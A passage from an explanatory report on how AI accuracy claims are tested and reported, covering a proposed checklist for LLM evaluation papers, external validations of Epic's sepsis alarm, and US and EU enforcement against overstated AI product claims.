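| 10 | Harness and number of turns | No harness, one reply per case |
| 11 | Prompting | One instruction, no worked examples |
| 12 | Sampling settings and number of runs | Default settings, one run per case |
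| 13 | Whether the conclusion fits the evidence | Covers this model on written cases only |

The three items with an asterisk are the core of the checklist. They would add about two sentences to most papers, and the audit proposes that journals refuse to review papers that lack them. Surprisingly, the test date isn't one of the three, although the audit had to guess it for most papers. The separate document that sets out VERSIO-AI in full instead proposes that journals reject papers that lack the model version or the test date. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they haven't reconciled the two rules. The second seems better, because a reader who knows the version and the date can look up which stronger models existed at the time.

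Suppose the model in the invented study named the right diagnosis in 104 of 200 cases, or 52%. With 200 cases, the 95% margin is about 7 points either way. The doctors averaged 74%. The paper could then replace "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" with this:

> In March 2026, GPT-4o mini (version gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18) named the correct diagnosis in 104 of 200 written cases (52%, 95% interval 45–59%). It had one attempt per case, with no tools, web search or worked examples. Five doctors reading the same cases averaged 74%. We did not test the stronger models available at the time.

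The new version replaces the word "fail", which means little without a standard, with the doctors' score. It also makes clear that the cases were written descriptions, which are easier to work from than a patient who forgets to mention a symptom.

A sentence for users could read, "Don't rely on GPT-4o mini alone for a diagnosis, because in March 2026 it got about half of 200 written cases wrong."

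A funder needs different advice. Before paying for a new approach to AI diagnosis, they should pay to run these 200 cases on the best current models with reasoning and tools, because this study tested only a cheap older model.

### Proposals to funders, and the objections

The audit recommends that funders require grant recipients to disclose the model and its settings, much as Burnell and colleagues proposed for item-by-item results. It also recommends that grants pay for access to the best models. Otherwise, independent academics may have to test old or free ones, while a few well-funded groups with close ties to industry do the most important tests. Gringras and Salahshoor name the US National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and UK Research and Innovation as funders with an interest in preventing this. Neither these funders nor any journal appears to have adopted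 VERSIO-AI.

Cost is a weaker objection for short questions than for long tasks. GPT-6 Astra cost about $1.10 per attempt on the everyday tasks in ShellBench, which take an agent many steps. At that price, three attempts at each of the 200 cases would cost $660, which is little compared with the cost of five doctors' time. But each six-day research project that Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent had a budget of $3,000 for tokens alone, and dozens of such projects would strain an academic grant. The international network also expects independent evaluators to be short of money and leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice.

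Gringras and Salahshoor couldn't determine how much of the gap is due to cost. They had planned to repeat their analysis against the best affordable model instead of the best model, but they didn't have the past prices they needed.

Lack of access is harder to fix with money. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and a hospital may be unable to send patient records to any outside company. A cheap model may also be the right one to test if patients use it. VERSIO-AI allows for these cases, because item 5 requires only that researchers match their claims to the model they tested. A paper on GPT-4o mini would pass if its claims were about cheap models, and fail if they were about the best AI.

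Some evidence supports the objection about box-ticking. *Frontier Lag* cites a study by Ko and colleagues of 159 papers on medical uses of language models in leading journals. Nearly all (96.9%) gave the model version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt and 6.3% stated whether the model had web access. Researchers seem to report what is easy to report. A checklist also wouldn't catch a paper that disclosed every setting but used a bad prompt. Reviewers would have to read the prompt and judge whether it tested the model fairly.

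When a paper discloses a poor setup, readers can at least discount the result. Reporting has been improving slowly without VERSIO-AI. The share of full texts that gave every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in early 2026. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat the audit in 2028, though they note that a separate study would be needed to show whether checklists had caused any improvement.

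## Accuracy claims made to buyers and investors

Checklists for academic papers are voluntary, but a company that overstates what its AI product can do may be breaking the law. Buyers still have to decide how far to trust a company's figures, because even honest figures can mislead. The Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital alarm, is a well-studied example.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but staff often can't recognize sepsis while it is developing. More than half of US hospitals use records software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model meant to warn staff of sepsis. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses.

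Epic reported a discrimination score between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. This score is the chance that the model rates a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anyone had published a thorough external validation, a test on data and in places the developer did not choose. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The discrimination score was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%) and raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

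For every 1,000 stays, that works out as follows.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patient developed sepsis | 22 | 44 |
| Patient did not | 159 | 775 |

Only 22 of the 181 alerts, or 12%, were right, so staff would have to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Overall accuracy would not have shown this problem, because a model that never raised an alert would have been right about 93% of these stays.

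### Why the accuracy fell

Part of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. It counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary, and dated the onset to when staff intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the model therefore learned to predict the cases clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them. He considered the definition imprecise and of little clinical use, though he didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong.

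The timing of the predictions mattered even more. The model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports the model's results for 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, calculated in three ways.

| Scores counted | Discrimination | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
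|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model looks excellent in the first row and no better than guessing in the last, although the patients and the software are the same. Staff need warnings before they notice the problem themselves, so the last row comes closest to measuring what the alarm adds. That standard is strict because Kamran and colleagues counted blood tests as signs of treatment, and a doctor may order those on a slight suspicion. Predicting earlier is also harder for any model. The score of a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders fell from 0.60 to 0.51.

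The model's accuracy also varied with the patients a hospital treated. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the published validations and found an average discrimination score of 0.65. Across nine hospitals in one network, scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so even the highest was below Epic's range. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A specialist hospital could therefore expect lower accuracy than an ordinary one.

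### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 study, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic said the researchers had skipped the tuning hospitals need to do before using the model and had chosen a low threshold, which suits a team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms.

That is true, but the threshold was within the range Epic recommended, and raising it would have made the model miss more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low discrimination score, which doesn't depend on any particular threshold.

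Epic also pointed out that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. This is a better argument, because an alarm is meant to catch those patients. But the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, so staff would have had to check about 38 patients to find each of the 183.

Epic told TechTarget that customers had "complete transparency" because their administrators could see the formula and the company published accuracy figures on a website for customers. That helps hospitals that already have the software, but not outside researchers who want to check the figures.

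An alarm with a poor discrimination score may still help if staff respond to it well. AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes* describes a trial that randomly assigned about 600 patients to ordinary care with or without Epic's alarm. After five months, the team concluded that withholding the alarm would be unethical. The team had also worked through every step of the hospital's response to sepsis, so the result doesn't show that the software would help a hospital that simply switched it on. Kamran and colleagues cite another study by Burgin and colleagues, in which patients did not get antibiotics any sooner with the model.

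### The second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, a few months before the critical study appeared, and released it in August 2022. The new version uses an international definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients. Epic said Sepsis-3 didn't exist when it developed the first model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The definition came out in 2016, two years before Epic released that model.

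Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had retrained it. They set the threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Discrimination | Visits with sepsis | Threshold needed | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
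|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, held up well and were a little low for two of the four. The new version also beat the old one everywhere. But a hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's threshold would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases, which is a good reason to test the model locally.

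The system with the best discrimination score did not have the most reliable alerts. If a model catches a share s of sepsis cases, wrongly flags a share f of other patients, and a share r of all patients develop sepsis, then

share of alerts that are right = s × r / (s × r + f × (1 − r))

At MetroHealth, the model wrongly flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis, but sepsis was so rare that false alerts still outnumbered correct ones by about four to one. At Oregon, it wrongly flagged 12% of patients without sepsis, yet a larger share of its alerts were correct because sepsis was more common there.

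The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour if a blood count wasn't ready, which excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases there.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without retraining it, at three hospitals near Boston. When they used each patient's highest score, as most studies do, the discrimination score was 0.86, with six false alerts for every correct one. When they checked predictions hour by hour, it was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one.

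One reason for the difference is that patients without sepsis usually went home within hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm. Another is that the per-patient method doesn't count alerts that come too early for patients who later develop sepsis, though a nurse still has to respond to them. In the four-system study, hour-by-hour results were also worse than per-patient ones, but the drop was much smaller. Retraining may explain part of the smaller drop, though the two studies also used different methods.

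In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version, but more than 100 still had the first.

### Claims to customers

Epic had test results to support its figures, although they turned out to be poor predictors of accuracy at other hospitals. US authorities have mostly pursued companies they accused of having little or no evidence for their claims.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarises pata records and drafts clinical notes. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same limit. At least four Texas hospitals used its products. The state's attorney general investigated and called the figures "likely inaccurate", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

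Evidence for such a low rate would be very hard to collect. By the rule of three, if the rate is per summary, people would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. They would also need a clear definition of "severe".

The two sides settled in September 2024. Pieces paid nothing and denied wrongdoing. It told Healthcare Dive that it stood by its error rate. The settlement required it to make clear disclosures about such metrics in future (Holland & Knight, 2024). It didn't establish the true error rate, so it gave the hospitals no better figure.

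In the same month, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced several cases against deceptive uses of AI, including one against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC's complaint alleged that the company had never tested whether its service worked as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal answers. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to notify past subscribers. The final order of February 2025 bars the company from claiming that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

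Workado sold an AI-text detector that it said was over 98% accurate. In testing, the model behind it recognised only about 53% of non-academic AI text, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025). Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* adds that the model was trained only on abstracts of scholarly articles, and that Workado had not built the model or tested it on marketing text, which is what its customers usually submitted.

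The 53% figure, which Truth in Advertising calls "a hair better than a coin toss", covers only text written by AI. A tool that caught 53% of AI text and almost never flagged human writing would be much better than a coin toss. It still wouldn't be 98% accurate on marketing text, and customers had no way to tell that the claim didn't apply to their work.

The FTC finalized its order against Workado in August 2025. The company has to keep the evidence for any accuracy claim and tell eligible customers about the settlement. The proposed terms, which included no payment, also required it to describe that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim.

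### Claims to investors

In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with two investment advisers in its first known cases of "AI washing", or false claims about using AI. Delphia had said its AI could use clients' data to predict which companies would "make it big". Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", according to Intelligize's *SEC Dings Investment Advisors for AI Washing; Are Public Companies Next?* The SEC found that neither firm was using AI in the ways it had advertised, and they paid a combined $400,000 (Carrier Management, 2024).

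These cases were simpler than Epic's because nobody had to measure how well the AI worked. The SEC only had to compare the advertisements with what the firms did.

The case against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, also concerns whether the AI existed as described. He raised more than $40 million and told investors that the app could buy goods from any online shop "without human intervention", except in unusual cases. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the US Attorney's Office alleges that the app completed "effectively zero percent" of purchases automatically, and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines did the work by hand.

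According to the April 2025 indictment, Nate had an internal dashboard that displayed the automation rate, but Saniger restricted access to it and called the data a trade secret. Investors needed the dashboard or the records of individual purchases to check the rate, because in a demonstration a purchase looks the same to the customer whether software or a person completes it. Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. These are allegations, and he is presumed innocent unless convicted.

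### Enforcement in 2026

These cases continued after the change of government in January 2025. The FTC has since brought and finished the Workado case, and prosecutors have charged Saniger. The FTC did cancel one order from its 2024 campaign in December 2025, against the writing tool Rytr, but that case was about fake customer reviews, not accuracy. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, writes that enforcement against misleading AI claims has not softened, and that scrutiny by federal regulators and the industry's own bodies has if anything increased.

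The SEC's work has changed more. Gibson Dunn (2026) reports that it brought fewer cases of all kinds in the first half of 2026, concentrated on fraud and continued to drop older litigation. The firm expects more fraud cases. That priority would cover an invented automation rate but might not cover an accuracy figure from a weak test. Gibson Dunn and Fleischaker's firm, Holland & Knight, both advise companies on such matters and have some interest in making enforcement sound serious, so the number of cases over the next year will be better evidence than either forecast.

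### Evidence before the claim

In the FTC's cases, a company can break the law by making a false or misleading claim, or by making a claim without already having adequate evidence for it. Under the second rule, the FTC doesn't have to prove that a product performs badly. Workado could not have defended its advertisement by testing the tool afterwards, even if the tool had passed. The final order requires "competent and reliable evidence" that supports a claim "at the time it is made", in the FTC's words.

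Under a similar SEC rule, advisers' advertisements must not state important facts unless the adviser can reasonably expect to be able to back them up. Criminal fraud is harder to prove because prosecutors have to show that Saniger knowingly deceived investors, so the dashboard matters as evidence of what he knew when he spoke to them.

It remains unclear how much evidence is enough. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) predicts that companies will need information about how they trained and tested a model. The Workado case suggests they also need to test the model on the kind of material customers will submit.

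Epic might well have passed a test like this, since it had results from three health organisations to support its figures. A requirement to hold evidence exposes invented figures more easily than real ones that don't carry over to other hospitals.

The rule also has little effect on claims that nobody can check. US courts generally treat phrases such as "revolutionary" or "world-class" as puffery, praise so vague that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. A listed company that predicts what its AI will do next year is also usually safe from investors' lawsuits over the prediction if it labels it as a forecast and gives specific warnings about what could go wrong. In 1954, Léon Dostert told research funders that machine translation might be ready in three to five years. His forecast would have been hard to challenge on these grounds, because he could not have had proof of it and didn't state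 it as fact.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires sellers of "high-risk" systems to state how accurate those systems are. These include systems that employers use to choose job applicants, systems that banks use to judge borrowers, and systems built into certain medical devices.

Article 15 requires such a system to be accurate enough for its purpose, and the seller must state its level of accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe the system's limits, including known or foreseeable circumstances that could lower its accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher.

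If the company selling an alarm like Epic's knows that it works less well in hospitals with many cancer patients, it might have to include that in the instructions. But the Act doesn't prescribe a measure for each kind of product. A company could declare a discrimination score of 0.86 and leave out the 24 false alerts for every correct one, unless regulators or the technical standards that go with the Act require more. The duty wouldn't apply to many products, such as a shopping app or a tool for checking marketing text, because they are not normally high-risk.

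These duties do not apply yet. For most high-risk systems they were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027. Systems built into products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. Until then, a European hospital that wants these figures has to rely on existing product law or ask for them in its contract.

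### Whether penalties reduce overclaiming

*Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets* (Velikodny, 2026) argues for aggressive SEC enforcement because competition pushes companies to look more advanced than they are. The penalties so far seem too small to outweigh that pressure. Suppose an exaggerated accuracy figure brings in $5 million in extra sales, and a regulator has a 5% chance of noticing and demanding $200,000. The expected penalty is $10,000. Bad publicity and private lawsuits add to the cost, and the threat of prison may deter founders from lying to investors about what their software does.

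Penalties also give companies a reason to be vague. A false claim of 98% accuracy can lead to a case, while a claim of "industry-leading accuracy" probably won't. If Pieces replaced its hallucination rate with "highly accurate", a phrase Texas says the company also used, it would have less to disclose and hospitals would have no figure to test. Nobody appears to have measured whether companies' claims became more accurate or just less specific after these cases.

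Enforcement probably discourages companies from inventing accuracy figures, but by itself it gives them no reason to publish real ones. The EU's requirement to state accuracy could give them one, and so could orders like Workado's, which make a company describe its evidence. Both would work better if they specified what to count. Buyers of a hospital alarm, for example, need to know the share of cases it catches and the number of false alerts for each correct one, counting only alerts that come before treatment.

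Hospitals can get those figures without waiting for a regulator, although Wong and colleagues note that many install such tools without testing them. The hospitals near Boston ran Epic's second version for 11 weeks, recording its scores without showing them to staff. That covered 1,049 cases of sepsis, enough to estimate the share the tool caught to within about three percentage points. A small hospital with 50 cases would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so it would do better to pool its results with those of similar hospitals.
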